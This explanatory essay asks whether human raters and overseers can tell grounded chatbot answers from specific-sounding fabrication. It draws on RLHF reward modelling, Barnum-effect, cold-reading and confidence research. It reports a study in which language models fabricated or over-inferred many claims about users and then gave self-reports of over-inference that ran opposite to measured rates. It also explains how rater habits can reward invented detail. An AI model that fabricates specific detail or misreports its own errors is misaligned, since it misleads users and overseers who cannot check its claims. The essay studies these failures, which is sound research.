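# Can human raters tell grounded answers from specific-sounding fabrication?

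## Ratings, overseers and what makes an answer grounded

Companies that build chatbots on large language models pay people to judge the replies. A rater scores or compares answers, and developers use the results to train or evaluate a model. An overseer decides whether to accept an answer, or a model's report of work it has done. Both regularly judge text that they have no practical way to check. They can then approve an answer for reasons other than evidence, either because it is full of exact names and dates or because it is so vague that hardly anything could count against it.

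Developers no longer train only on human judgement. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements supply the reward, alongside two newer methods. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, a second language model can mark the answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. People still do much of the work. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. At OpenAI, contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several replies, according to leaked guides reported by Cox in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026). Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says the balance between human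 and AI judgements in the newest models is unknown.

### How a comparison becomes a reward

Preference data record which of two or more answers raters chose. Typically, a rater sees one prompt with two answers side by side and picks a point on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales without a tie option. Before training, developers often discard how strongly the rater preferred an answer and keep only which one won.

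*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a recent public dataset of 40,476 comparisons built with a careful rating process. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a six-step scale and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The instructions encouraged them to search the web and barred them from using language models. The researchers then kept the three judgements that agreed best and dropped any pair on which even those three lay far apart. This filter selects for agreement, which is useful, but three raters who all lack the same source can all accept the same fabrication.

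Raters' instructions vary between projects. The raters in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) were told to rely only on their own opinions and preferences. In an earlier Anthropic project, which *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes, crowd workers largely used their own intuitions about what "helpful" meant. The best-documented case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors' instructions put helpfulness above truthfulness when they were producing training data, but the researchers reversed that order for the final evaluations. A rater who followed the instructions for training data could therefore prefer the less truthful of two answers.

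People cannot rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers fit a reward model: a second model that predicts which answer raters would choose. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The standard way to connect these numbers to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recounts, began as a model of matches between players. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, it gives the probability that a rater prefers y₁:

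P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, d is the gap between the two scores, and e is about 2.718. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. A probability suits the data better than a fixed verdict because the same rater may choose differently on a second look. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged the same pairs again three days later, they favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons.

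Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss, which training minimizes, is −log P(chosen beats rejected). If the reward model gave the chosen answer a 73% chance, the loss is about 0.31, while a 27% chance gives a loss of about 1.31 and a larger correction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs for each prompt.

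The formula uses only the gap between scores. Adding five points to every answer's score would change no prediction, so a score has no natural zero and no level at which an answer counts as true. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, at the average score of answers their contractors had written. A rater's choice also carries very little information, because the record is the same whether the rater picked an answer for its accuracy, its tone or an impressive date. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's book, notes that the reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty and much else into one number.

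The last stage trains the chatbot itself. It writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because a model can drift towards odd text that happens to score well, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the same model gave it before this stage began. The weight β, set at 0.02, controls the size of the penalty for departing from the starting point. The penalty limits how far the model moves, so if raters have favoured invented dates, it slows the move towards them without reversing it.

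### What an overseer does differently

Raters comparing two answers can prefer one even when both are bad because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown. Wang and colleagues let their raters select "neither response is valid", but they removed every pair for which anyone chose that option, so the reward model's training data included no judgements that both answers were worthless.

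An overseer usually has one answer, with no alternative to compare it with, and decides whether to accept it, reject it or ask for more. That decision has direct consequences, such as a company merging the code or a doctor relying on the summary. The overseer may know the situation far better than a hired rater, who did not write the prompt and has to guess what its author wanted. But the overseer of an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, often sees only a report of work they did not watch. An overseer's mistake does its damage in the case at hand. One rater's mistake has little effect among tens of thousands of comparisons, but a habit that many raters share is trained into the reward model and then affects the answers users receive.

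### Grounded, inferred, fabricated

An invented example helps to keep the terms apart. A model has one source about a town library and knows nothing else on the subject. The source reads: "The reading room opened in spring 1911. Public subscription paid for it." (A public subscription is a fund to which many people each give money.) A user asks when the reading room opened and who paid. Here are four possible answers:

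- **A:** "It opened in spring 1911, and public subscription paid for it."
- **B:** "It opened in the early twentieth century, with community support."
- **C:** "It opened on 14 April 1911, with a gift of £2,400 from a mill owner."
- **D:** "I don't know."

A claim is the smallest part of an answer that evidence can support or contradict on its own. Answer C makes four claims in one sentence, and they don't all get the same result when checked against the source.

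| Claim in C | What the source has | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The year was 1911 | 1911 | Supported |
| The day was 14 April | Spring, with no month or day | Unsupported |
| The sum was £2,400 | No sum | Unsupported |
| A mill owner paid | Public subscription paid | Contradicted |

In answer C, a single mill owner paid, whereas according to the source the public paid by subscription. A mill owner could have been one of the subscribers.

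A claim is grounded when the model had evidence that supports it, such as a source, a record or something the user said. Both claims in A are grounded, and so is the year in C. An inferred claim goes a step beyond the evidence, which may support that step strongly or weakly. "Many local people gave small sums" would be a fairly safe inference from the words "public subscription", while "the town had no rich patron" would be a much weaker one. A claim is fabricated when the model states it as fact without evidence, even if it happens to be true. The day, the sum and the donor in C are all fabricated, and there is also evidence against the claim about the donor. These fabrications sound specific because they are names and numbers, which usually signal knowledge.

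A specific claim rules out more possibilities than a vague one. If "the early twentieth century" means 1901 to 1930, it leaves about 11,000 days on which the reading room could have opened. "Spring 1911" (March to May) leaves 92, and "14 April 1911" leaves one. A detailed answer can still be grounded. A is much more specific than B, and the source supports all of it, whereas C adds detail that the source does not support.

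Whether an answer is grounded is a separate question from whether it is true. Ouyang and colleagues covered both with the word "truthful" in their instructions to raters, which said that an answer should not make up details missing from the input or give clearly false information about the world. If the town archive showed that the room really did open on 14 April, the day in C would be true but still fabricated, because the model had no way of knowing it, and rewarding it would reward guessing. If the source had the year wrong, A would be grounded but false. A rater who searches the web is mostly testing for truth, while one who checks the answer against the model's source is testing for grounding.

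Grounding also depends on what the model had to go on, so the same words can change their status. Without the source, D would be the right answer, and the wording of A would be a fabrication that came out true. With the source in hand, D fabricates nothing about the library but fails a user whose question had an answer. (Facts that a model retains from its training are harder to place, since there is usually no passage for a rater to compare them with. The example leaves them out.)

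The other distinction is between confidence, which is how firmly an answer states a claim, and specificity, which is how much the claim rules out. "It certainly opened at some point in the early twentieth century" is confident but vague, while "It may have opened on 14 April 1911" is hesitant but very specific. An answer that openly offers the date as a guess isn't fabricating, because it doesn't state the date as fact. But the date is still ungrounded, because nothing in the source supports the 14th over the 15th.

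### Two ways to be wrong about the reading room

Now suppose that a rater has the question and the answers but not the source. B is likely to pass because a great many libraries opened in the early twentieth century with some kind of community support. Someone who had never seen the source could have written the same sentence. Psychologists describe a similar effect with Barnum statements, which are true of nearly everyone but which readers take as descriptions of them in particular. Nothing in B is fabricated, since the source supports both of its claims. The rater's mistake is to credit B with knowledge it doesn't show, and checking the source might not correct this, because the rater would find both claims there.

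C, by contrast, passes because the rater cannot check it. Its date and sum look like details a person would write down only after looking them up, and nothing the rater can see contradicts them. With the source, the rater could check them in seconds. If the rater prefers C to A, the comparison enters the preference data as a win for C, and fitting a model to that data raises C's score relative to A's. The data doesn't record that only one of C's four claims had support.

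General suspicion is a poor remedy, because a rater who distrusts every exact date will catch C but may well also mark down A for its 1911. A rater who trusts everything will pass every answer that gives an exact date. Discrimination (d′), which is how well a rater separates grounded answers from fabricated ones, therefore differs from response bias (c), which is how readily the rater accepts or flags answers in general.

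## Why vague and inferred statements feel specific

Psychologists have studied statements like answer B about the town library ("the early twentieth century, with community support") since the 1940s, mostly in descriptions of people's personalities. They call these Barnum statements, and they call readers' willingness to accept them the Barnum effect, after the American circus owner P. T. Barnum. In a typical experiment, people take a personality test and then rate how well a written description fits them, without knowing that everyone got the same description.

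### One sketch for 39 students

Forer described the best-known experiment in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He had 39 students in his introductory psychology class fill in a questionnaire about hobbies, reading, job duties and secret hopes. A week later he gave each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Because the class also had a quiz that day, Forer could seat the students two places apart without arousing suspicion, so nobody saw a neighbour's sheet.

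The students rated the questionnaire as a test of personality and the sketch as a description of themselves, both from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect):

| Rating | Students giving it to the test | Students giving it to the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 16 |
| 4 | 25 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

The students then marked each statement as true, false or uncertain. On average they accepted 10.2 of the 13, but acceptance varied widely between statements. All but one student agreed that they tended to criticise themselves, and the same number agreed that they sometimes had serious doubts about their decisions. Only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were "pretty unrealistic".

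The students' overall ratings matched these answers poorly. Sixteen students called the sketch perfect, but only two accepted all 13 statements, so at least 14 called it perfect without accepting every statement. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the test a 4. Students who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but the number they accepted had no significant relationship to their rating of the test. Forer concluded that overall evaluations are more likely to mislead than evaluations of single statements, which also supports having raters judge a model's answer claim by claim.

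Forer was criticizing "personal validation", the practice of testing a method by asking clients whether its results fit them. A nightclub graphologist, who read character from handwriting, had told Forer that his clients' agreement proved his readings were accurate. Forer replied that a psychologist could do as well blindfolded. But his experiment had no comparison group, and he picked statements that would fit nearly everyone, so it doesn't show whether the students would have preferred a real profile.

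After learning about the trick, some students also remembered being less impressed than they had been. Three weeks later, 32 of them wrote down their ratings from memory. Of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5, eight recalled a lower number, and nobody recalled a higher one. People who learn that a text fooled them may therefore underestimate how convincing they found it.

The demonstration still works. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024) reports on 2,269 psychology students who took a fake test online before their first course on measurement. About 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it as future psychologists. The students were judging the test, as in the middle column of the table above, and had not yet studied how to evaluate one. On a smaller scale, Wegbreit fooled introductory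 students with a fake profile supposedly based on their handwriting, as described in *Time to Write Off Handwriting Analysis of Personality* (2025).

### Doubtful inferences among safe ones

The name "Barnum effect" comes from *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (Meehl, 1956), a lecture on how psychologists turn test results into descriptions of patients. Meehl complained that many reports succeeded because they were trivial. For example, it is safe to tell a psychiatric patient that he has some trouble relating emotionally to others, because nearly all psychiatric patients do. His definition also covered reports in which safe statements make it harder to notice inferences that are neither trivial nor reliable.

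His argument rests on base rates, meaning how common a trait is before anyone runs a test. Suppose a test detects 80% of patients with brain damage and wrongly flags 15% of the others, and one patient in ten has brain damage. Among 1,000 patients, the test flags 80 of the 100 who have it and 135 of the 900 who don't. A flagged patient has only about a 37% chance of having brain damage, even though the test is fairly good.

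Suppose a report contains ten statements, of which eight are true of 95% of patients and two are inferences with a 37% chance of being right. On average, about 8.3 of the ten will be right. A reader who goes by the overall impression will think well of the report, although the only two statements specific to the patient are each more likely wrong than right. A model's answer can mix claims in the same way. If it says that a town library served local families, relied on public goodwill and opened on 14 April 1911, the first two claims will pass almost any check, and a rater may assume the date is right too.

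### What makes people accept a sketch

Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed the experiments that followed Forer's. Some statements in the personality sketches are vague, and others cover both possibilities, such as being cheerful in general but depressed at times. A statement can also flatter the reader or describe the reader's whole group, as when a psychologist tells a student that study is not always easy.

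People rate a personality sketch as more accurate when they are told it is specifically about them. In 1972 Snyder and Larson told one group that they had derived the description for each person individually, and told another that it was generally true of people. Both groups read the same text, but the first rated it as more accurate. Hyman (1977), in *Cold Reading*, gives typical ratings of between 3 and 4 out of 5 for a sketch presented as true of everyone, and about 4.5 for one presented as personal. Most later studies found the same effect, although two in Dickson and Kelly's review found no significant difference. This matters for chatbots that remember their users, because opening an answer with "Based on what you've told me" presents it as personal whether or not the rest draws on anything the user said.

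People also accepted flattering versions of a sketch more readily than unflattering ones. This evidence is harder to interpret, because changing how pleasant a statement is may also change how many people it is true of. Hyman and his students at Harvard tried to separate the two influences. They collected statements that at least 80% of students endorsed, then had other students judge how desirable and how general each one was. The most acceptable mixture had about 75% desirable statements that seemed particular to a few people and about 25% undesirable ones that seemed common to everyone. Hyman thought the undesirable statements made the rest more plausible.

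The supposed source of a sketch has a less consistent effect. Dickson and Kelly concluded that the status of the person delivering a sketch made little difference unless the sketch was unfavourable. They also found no reliable advantage for computer printouts over handwritten results. In 1984 Baillargeon and Danis found no sign that a computer's prestige made unfavourable descriptions easier to accept, though they had expected it to. None of these computers held a conversation, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. However, Hyman found that the method said to be behind a sketch could matter. He gave students the same stock sketch, telling half that it came from astrology and half that it came from a new Harvard personality test. The two groups rated the individual statements equally true, but the students who believed the sketch came from the test rated it higher as a whole. The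 astrology group explained the sketch's success by saying that the statements would fit anyone.

Training seems to offer some protection. In a 1977 study by Greene, students in an advanced class for psychology majors rated generic sketches lower than less advanced students did. In 1976 Schroeder and Lesyk had people judge how informative and useful they found generic sketches and sketches based on real test results. First-year students could not tell the two apart, whereas clinical psychology students rated the real ones significantly higher. Work experience alone may not be enough, since Stagner found in 1958 that personnel managers accepted generic descriptions as readily as college students did. The clinical students, by contrast, knew what a test can reveal and which traits are common. A rater judging answers about libraries would need equivalent knowledge of libraries.

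### How cold readers use the client's own knowledge

A cold reader is a fortune-teller, palm reader or similar performer who persuades a stranger that he knows all about them. Hyman, a psychologist who had read palms for money as a teenager, explained how it works. At its simplest, the reader delivers a stock speech much like Forer's sketch. A more skilled reader begins with general remarks, watches the client's face and posture, and follows up whatever gets a reaction. (As the entry in Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading* points out, a memorised speech and an interactive reading rely on quite different psychological mechanisms, though people often use one name for both.)

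Hyman retells a story from the 1930s in which a woman of about thirty visited a character reader. She wore expensive jewellery, a wedding ring, a cheap black dress and shoes of a kind advertised for people with foot trouble. The reader reasoned that her husband had recently died and left her without money, and that she now had a job that kept her standing. He guessed that she had received a proposal and felt guilty about marrying so soon, and he told her to go ahead. In the terms used for model answers, these were inferred claims, and the later inferences were much weaker than the early ones. Because they turned out to be right, she had no reason to ask how much of the reading was guesswork. (A story that people retell because the guesses came off says little about how often such guesses fail.)

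Readers also "fish" for information by phrasing a statement as a question, then asserting it if the client responds well. Clients often forget that they supplied the answer. Hyman watched one woman talk for about three-quarters of a tea-leaf reading. Afterwards she insisted that she had not spoken at all, and she praised the reader for telling her things she had said herself. A chatbot can produce a similar result, without any intention to deceive, by rephrasing a user's earlier remarks. Hyman's example was Doctor, a 1960s conversation program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that turned people's sentences back into questions and filled gaps with stock phrases. Some users refused to believe that no human was replying.

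Hyman considered it most important to get the client to do the interpreting. The reader first warns that his words may not come out quite right and asks the client to fit them to their own life. The client then searches their memory for a matching event and later remembers the reading in terms of that event. For example, they might remember "You have had doubts about a big decision" as a remark about leaving a particular job. A vague statement comes to feel specific because the person receiving it supplies the detail and credits it to the person who made the statement.

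The sociologist Harold Garfinkel showed how far such interpretation can go. He told people they were trying a new kind of counselling and had them ask yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem. The answers came from a table of random numbers, yet the typical participant felt that the counsellor understood the problem and was giving sound advice. After years of reading palms, Hyman believed in palmistry until he tried a colleague's suggestion to tell clients the opposite of what their lines indicated. These readings were just as successful.

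Hyman attributed this to the way people normally understand language, not to stupidity. People fill gaps in almost everything they read or hear, usually correctly. A rater who reads "with community support" and pictures a fund-raising committee is using the same ability that makes conversation possible.

### Real profiles against fake ones

Experiments that offer people a real profile alongside a fake one come closest to the rater's task, because they test whether people can tell which text draws on evidence. In 1955 Sundberg gave 44 students the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a widely used personality questionnaire, and two experienced psychologists wrote a description of each student from the results. Hyman reports that each student then saw this description next to a generic one, and 26 of the 44 (59%) chose the generic one as the better fit. If all 44 had tossed a coin,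 a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten. The study therefore gives little reason to think that students preferred the fake description, but it also shows no sign that they could recognise the real one.

In 1970, Merrens and Richards found stronger evidence of a preference when they compared a generic description with interpretations of 120 people's actual test scores. Their participants rated the generic description higher and significantly preferred it. Someone choosing the more accurate text may reasonably pick the generic one, because it avoids points on which people differ. A real profile has to cover those points, so it will sometimes be wrong.

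People are better at recognizing their own personality profile when the fake alternative is not generic. In *Science versus the stars*, Wyman and Vyse (2008) gave 52 college students one real and one bogus summary of their results on the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, and asked them to pick the real one. The students chose correctly more often than chance would predict, but not when the summaries were generated from astrological birth charts. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2012) pointed out that even on the questionnaire the students fell well short of perfect accuracy, although they had only one fake to reject and had answered the questions just weeks before.

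In 1979 Greene and two colleagues tested an even sharper contrast, between a person's real profile and its exact opposite. Final-year and graduate students reliably chose the real one. Second-year students did so only in the second of two experiments, and the researchers suspected that the first group of 17 was too small to show a modest effect. The students were better at recognising their results on an aptitude test than on a personality test, perhaps because grades and exams give them plenty of information about their abilities.

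### Accepting a true statement is no error

Accepting these statements isn't necessarily gullible. Most people do criticise themselves at times, so a student who ticks the statement about self-criticism as true is right. Dickson and Kelly also noted that people accept many Barnum statements because the statements fit and because people have nothing else to compare them with.

The reply is that the error lies in what people conclude about the source. Forer's students were entitled to accept 10 of the 13 statements, but those statements gave them almost no reason to rate the test at 4 or 5. A likelihood ratio makes the difference exact. It compares how probable an observation is under two explanations:

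likelihood ratio = P(reader confirms the claim | writer knew about this person) / P(reader confirms the claim | writer knew nothing about this person)

Multiplying the odds that the writer knew something by this ratio gives the new odds. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that an informed writer never makes a mistake, so the top of the ratio is 1. The bottom is the share of people who would confirm the claim anyway. In Forer's class, 38 of 39 students accepted the statement about self-criticism, so the ratio is 39/38, or about 1.03. For a claim that only 5% of people would confirm, the ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. The table starts from a 10% chance that the writer knew something about the person.

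| What the reader confirms | Likelihood ratio | New chance that the writer knew something |
|---|---|---|
| One claim that 38 of 39 people accept | 1.03 | 10.2% |
| Thirteen such claims | 1.40 | 13.5% |
| One claim true of 5% of people | 20 | 69% |

Even if the 13 claims are independent, as the middle row assumes, the reader learns far less from a whole page of safe statements than from one unusual statement that turns out to be right. An unusual statement that turns out to be wrong also counts against the writer. If informed writers were right 90% of the time, one such error would cut the odds that the writer is informed to about a tenth of what they had been.

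The denominator depends on what an uninformed writer could have guessed. Few women of thirty are widows, but the proportion must be much higher among those who wear a wedding ring and a cheap black dress. Once a client considers what her ring and dress revealed, the reader's correct guess that her husband has died becomes weaker evidence of insight. A model can make similar guesses from what the prompt reveals.

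Whether people notice how common a statement is seems to depend on how the researcher asks. In 1977 Greene asked people separately whether a generic sketch was accurate and whether it described them as a unique person. They said it was accurate but did not describe them uniquely, and they recognised that it would fit their classmates equally well. When other researchers had people rate the same sketch for themselves and for people in general, they rated it truer of themselves. Dickson and Kelly suggested that asking directly may give people the idea that a description can be accurate without being unique. They doubted that people make this distinction unprompted, since so many treat an accurate sketch as proof that the test works.

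*Belief in Astrology* (French, Fowler and colleagues, 1991) tested the objection directly. The study gave 52 people, whose average age was 18, three horoscopes each: one cast from their date of birth, one cast for somebody else and one made up of Forer's statements. On a five-point scale of accuracy, the Forer version averaged 3.69, against 3.08 for the person's own horoscope and 3.06 for the other person's. Participants also rated each horoscope on a four-point scale from "very general" to "very applicable to you personally". They rated the Forer version the most personal, at 2.96 against 2.42 and 2.33, and 20 of the 52 considered it evidence for astrology. This seems to contradict Greene, but the scale treats "general" and "applicable to you" as opposites, when a statement about self-criticism is both. Greene avoided that problem by asking two separate questions.

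Asking whether a description is unique to its subject can also mislead raters, because a false description can seem unique. In 1984 Harris and Greene gave students a generic description, their real results on the California Psychological Inventory, and a false version that reversed those results. The students rated the generic description as the most accurate but the least individual, so even the reversed profile seemed more individual than the generic one. A rater who asked "Could this have been written about any library?" would catch answer B but miss answer C, which has an invented date and donor.

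### Invented user profiles

Chatbots with memory now write about individual users, as Forer pretended to do in his sketch, often from very little information. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how much of what these chatbots write is supported. They created 150 fictional users, each with a profile of 15 attributes, and gave 12 language models only three facts about each user. One user, for example, worked as a software engineer, had gone rock climbing and had a cat that spilled coffee. The models then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the user's home.

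Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, split the responses into 143,616 claims about the users and put each into one of four classes. The shares below are averages over the 12 models.

| Class | Relation to the three facts | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates them | A user who enjoyed a climbing trip likes rock climbing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Adds one common-sense step | A user watching anime at 4 a.m. may be a night owl | 32.5% |
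| Stereotype | Relies on the user's group | A software engineer has a modern, functional home | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in them | A climber with a cat wants a partner who loves adventure | 31.1% |

Sun and colleagues count both stereotypes and fabrications as "over-inference", which made up 35% to 49% of claims, depending on the model. Stereotypes are very weak inferences. Without them, the share of claims with no evidence at all was 24% to 39%. The labels depend only on the three facts, not on the user's full profile, so a correct guess still counts as over-inference.

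To check the judging model, one person labelled 400 claims without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on the exact class for 89.8% of the claims, and on the simpler question of whether a claim went too far for 95%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86 for the exact class and 0.90 for the simpler question. In 14 of the 20 disagreements on the simpler question, the person objected to a claim that the model had passed. If the same pattern held across the whole dataset, the average rate of over-inference would be roughly 45% rather than 42%. Because only one person labelled the claims, the study can't show how often two people would agree.

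The tasks encouraged the models to invent details. The instructions told them to be "specific and personalized", and nobody can describe a stranger's home from three facts without guessing. Over-inference reached 58% on that task but only 27% on the birthday present task, where a model could build on a hobby the user had mentioned. The scoring was also strict. Even the claim in a travel plan that the user was planning a trip counted as unsupported. The overall percentages therefore reflect how models behave when asked for detail more than how they behave in ordinary conversation. When the researchers asked the models directly what they could infer from the facts, the judge marked less than 5% of the answers as incorrect.

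When asked to check their own work, most models were fairly good at picking out which of their responses contained more over-inference. But their self-reports are unreliable for comparing one model with another. Qwen3-8B reported the least over-inference (13%) and had the most according to the judge (49%). Across all 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to have more according to the judge, though the trend is uncertain with so few models.

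A small pilot tracked the models' memories of two fictional users over eight rounds of conversation. The models were told to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes per user. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" for one user even after that user mentioned visiting a big city for the first time.

The study measures what models invent but not whether people believe it, because no one acted as the user. The Barnum experiments suggest which inventions people would believe. One model described a home with warm lighting, comfortable seating and a few plants. These details have no basis in the three facts, but they could describe a great many people's homes.

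### When the reader does not know the subject

People reading their own profile can check it against a lifetime of memories, which protects them from many specific falsehoods. Dickson and Kelly give the example "You have two eyes, one brown and one grey", which hardly anyone would accept. The protection isn't complete, since some students in the studies they reviewed accepted specific but wrong feedback to some degree. Still, it helps explain why fake sketches rely on safe generalities, since readers would often reject an exact claim.

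Raters often lack this protection. Someone who has never heard of the town library cannot compare "14 April 1911" with anything they remember, so a specific claim loses its usual risk. The likelihood ratio of 20 doesn't apply either, because it describes a claim that the reader has confirmed, and this rater has seen only that the answer contains an exact date. The relevant ratio is how often a model gives exact dates when it has a source, divided by how often it gives them when it has none. If a model does so equally often in both cases, the ratio is 1, and the date is no evidence that the model knew anything about the library.

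## Why detail and confidence pass for knowledge

People who can't check a precise statement often take its precision as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. Answer C about the town library ("It opened on 14 April 1911, with a gift of £2,400 from a mill owner") gives an exact day, a sum of money and the donor's occupation, all without hedging. Psychologists have studied how people respond to cues like these in advice, testimony and lectures.

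### A narrow miss or a broad hit

An estimate should be informative as well as right. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), participants in three studies ranked estimates of unknown quantities. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the questions, which was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. The researchers told respondents that the correct answer was 159 and asked which estimate was better, 140 to 150 or 50 to 300. About 90% chose 140 to 150, although only the wider range contained the answer.

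Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy by dividing the error by the precision that the speaker claimed:

normalized error = |t − m| / g

Here t is the true answer, m is the middle of the range and g is its width. The narrow estimate has a normalized error of 14/10, or 1.4, and the wide one 16/250, or about 0.06. The wide estimate is far more accurate by this measure, but much less informative. A model that adds accuracy and informativeness together matched participants' rankings.

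The respondents' choice is easy to defend. The middle of the narrow range was off by 14 countries and the middle of the wide range by 16, so the narrow range was slightly better for anyone who needed a single figure. But the respondents knew that the narrow range had only just missed the true number. A rater reading answer C doesn't know how far off the date might be, and "a mill owner" isn't close to "public subscription" in the way that 150 is close to 159.

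Yaniv and Foster also point out that listeners can reward an estimate for being informative as soon as they hear it, but can't reward it for being accurate until they learn the truth. A rater who never finds out when the library opened can therefore reward an answer only for being informative.

Speakers seem to respond to this incentive. Yaniv and Foster (1997) asked 43 people for ranges they were 95% sure contained the right answers, but only 43% of the ranges did. To reach 95%, the median respondent would have needed ranges 17 times as wide. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, even when they were free to be vaguer. A "don't know" option let them avoid giving such answers.

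### Precise numbers and trivial details

Jerez-Fernandez and two colleagues tested in 2014 whether precise numbers make a speaker seem more confident. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 187 undergraduates read answers to ten questions and rated people who gave answers like "2,611 miles" as more confident than those who gave answers like "2,600 miles". In a second study, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of goods with help from audience suggestions such as "$63" or "$60". When choosing advisers for later rounds, they preferred people who had given more precise figures. Answer C could exploit this further by changing its round £2,400 to £2,413, which would probably look better researched.

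Details that have little to do with the question can also impress people. In the late 1980s, Bell and Loftus had mock jurors read court cases in which eyewitnesses contradicted each other. In a civil case, the amount of detail on each side influenced whom the jurors believed and how they divided the blame. In a robbery and murder case, the amount of detail in the prosecution witness's account influenced judgments of guilt. Some jurors inferred that a witness who remembered more of the trivial details also remembered the culprit better.

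That inference may be backwards. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who identified a culprit correctly had less accurate memories of peripheral details. The effect on jurors is also unreliable. In 1994, Bell and Jones found that minor details had no significant effect on judgments of honesty in four studies.

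Too much precision can make a claim less believable, as extra decimal places did for estimates of health risks in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a principle that may explain this: precision should match how uncertain the outcome is, so speakers lose credibility when they give an exact prediction of something nobody can calculate. A library's opening date doesn't raise that suspicion, because people look up facts like that.

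### Confident advisers before and after the truth comes out

Price and Stone called the assumption that more confident advice is better the "confidence heuristic". Their participants compared two fictional financial advisers, who estimated the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. Both advisers always leaned the same way, but one gave more extreme estimates, such as 80% where the other said 65%. Two-thirds of participants preferred to hire the more extreme, overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University (2001). Both advisers leaned the right way on 18 of the 24 stocks, so the more extreme one may simply have looked more clearly right.

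Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied advisers' confidence separately from their accuracy. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, then received advice and could revise their estimates. The fictional advisers gave ten-pound ranges with either high (95% on average) or low (30%) confidence. Some advisers were right about every photograph, and others were wrong about every one.

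In the second of two experiments, 377 people each saw five photographs. One group learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, and another never did. A third group could get this feedback by giving up one of the lottery tickets that participants earned for good estimates. The researchers measured persuasion as the share of the distance that people moved from their first estimate towards the advice, with 0 for ignoring it and 1 for adopting it.

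| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Persuasion by confident advisers | Persuasion by hesitant advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, the difference between confident and hesitant advisers was not statistically significant, but accurate advisers scored 0.82 and inaccurate ones 0.53. Participants also rated confident advisers who were wrong as less credible than hesitant advisers who were equally wrong. Without feedback, accuracy made almost no difference (0.77 against 0.79), and how far people moved depended on the adviser's confidence.

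The group that could buy feedback most resembles raters who can check an answer but lose time doing so. In that group, 35% of people with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one, so confidence discouraged the checking that could have exposed a bad adviser. Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisers scored 0.83 and hesitant ones 0.42. The scores were almost equal among buyers, but people who choose to check may be less easily swayed anyway.

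Participants rated confident, accurate advisers as less credible when there was no feedback than when feedback showed the advisers were right, but the advisers were about as persuasive in both cases. A rater's stated trust in an answer may therefore understate how much the answer influences them.

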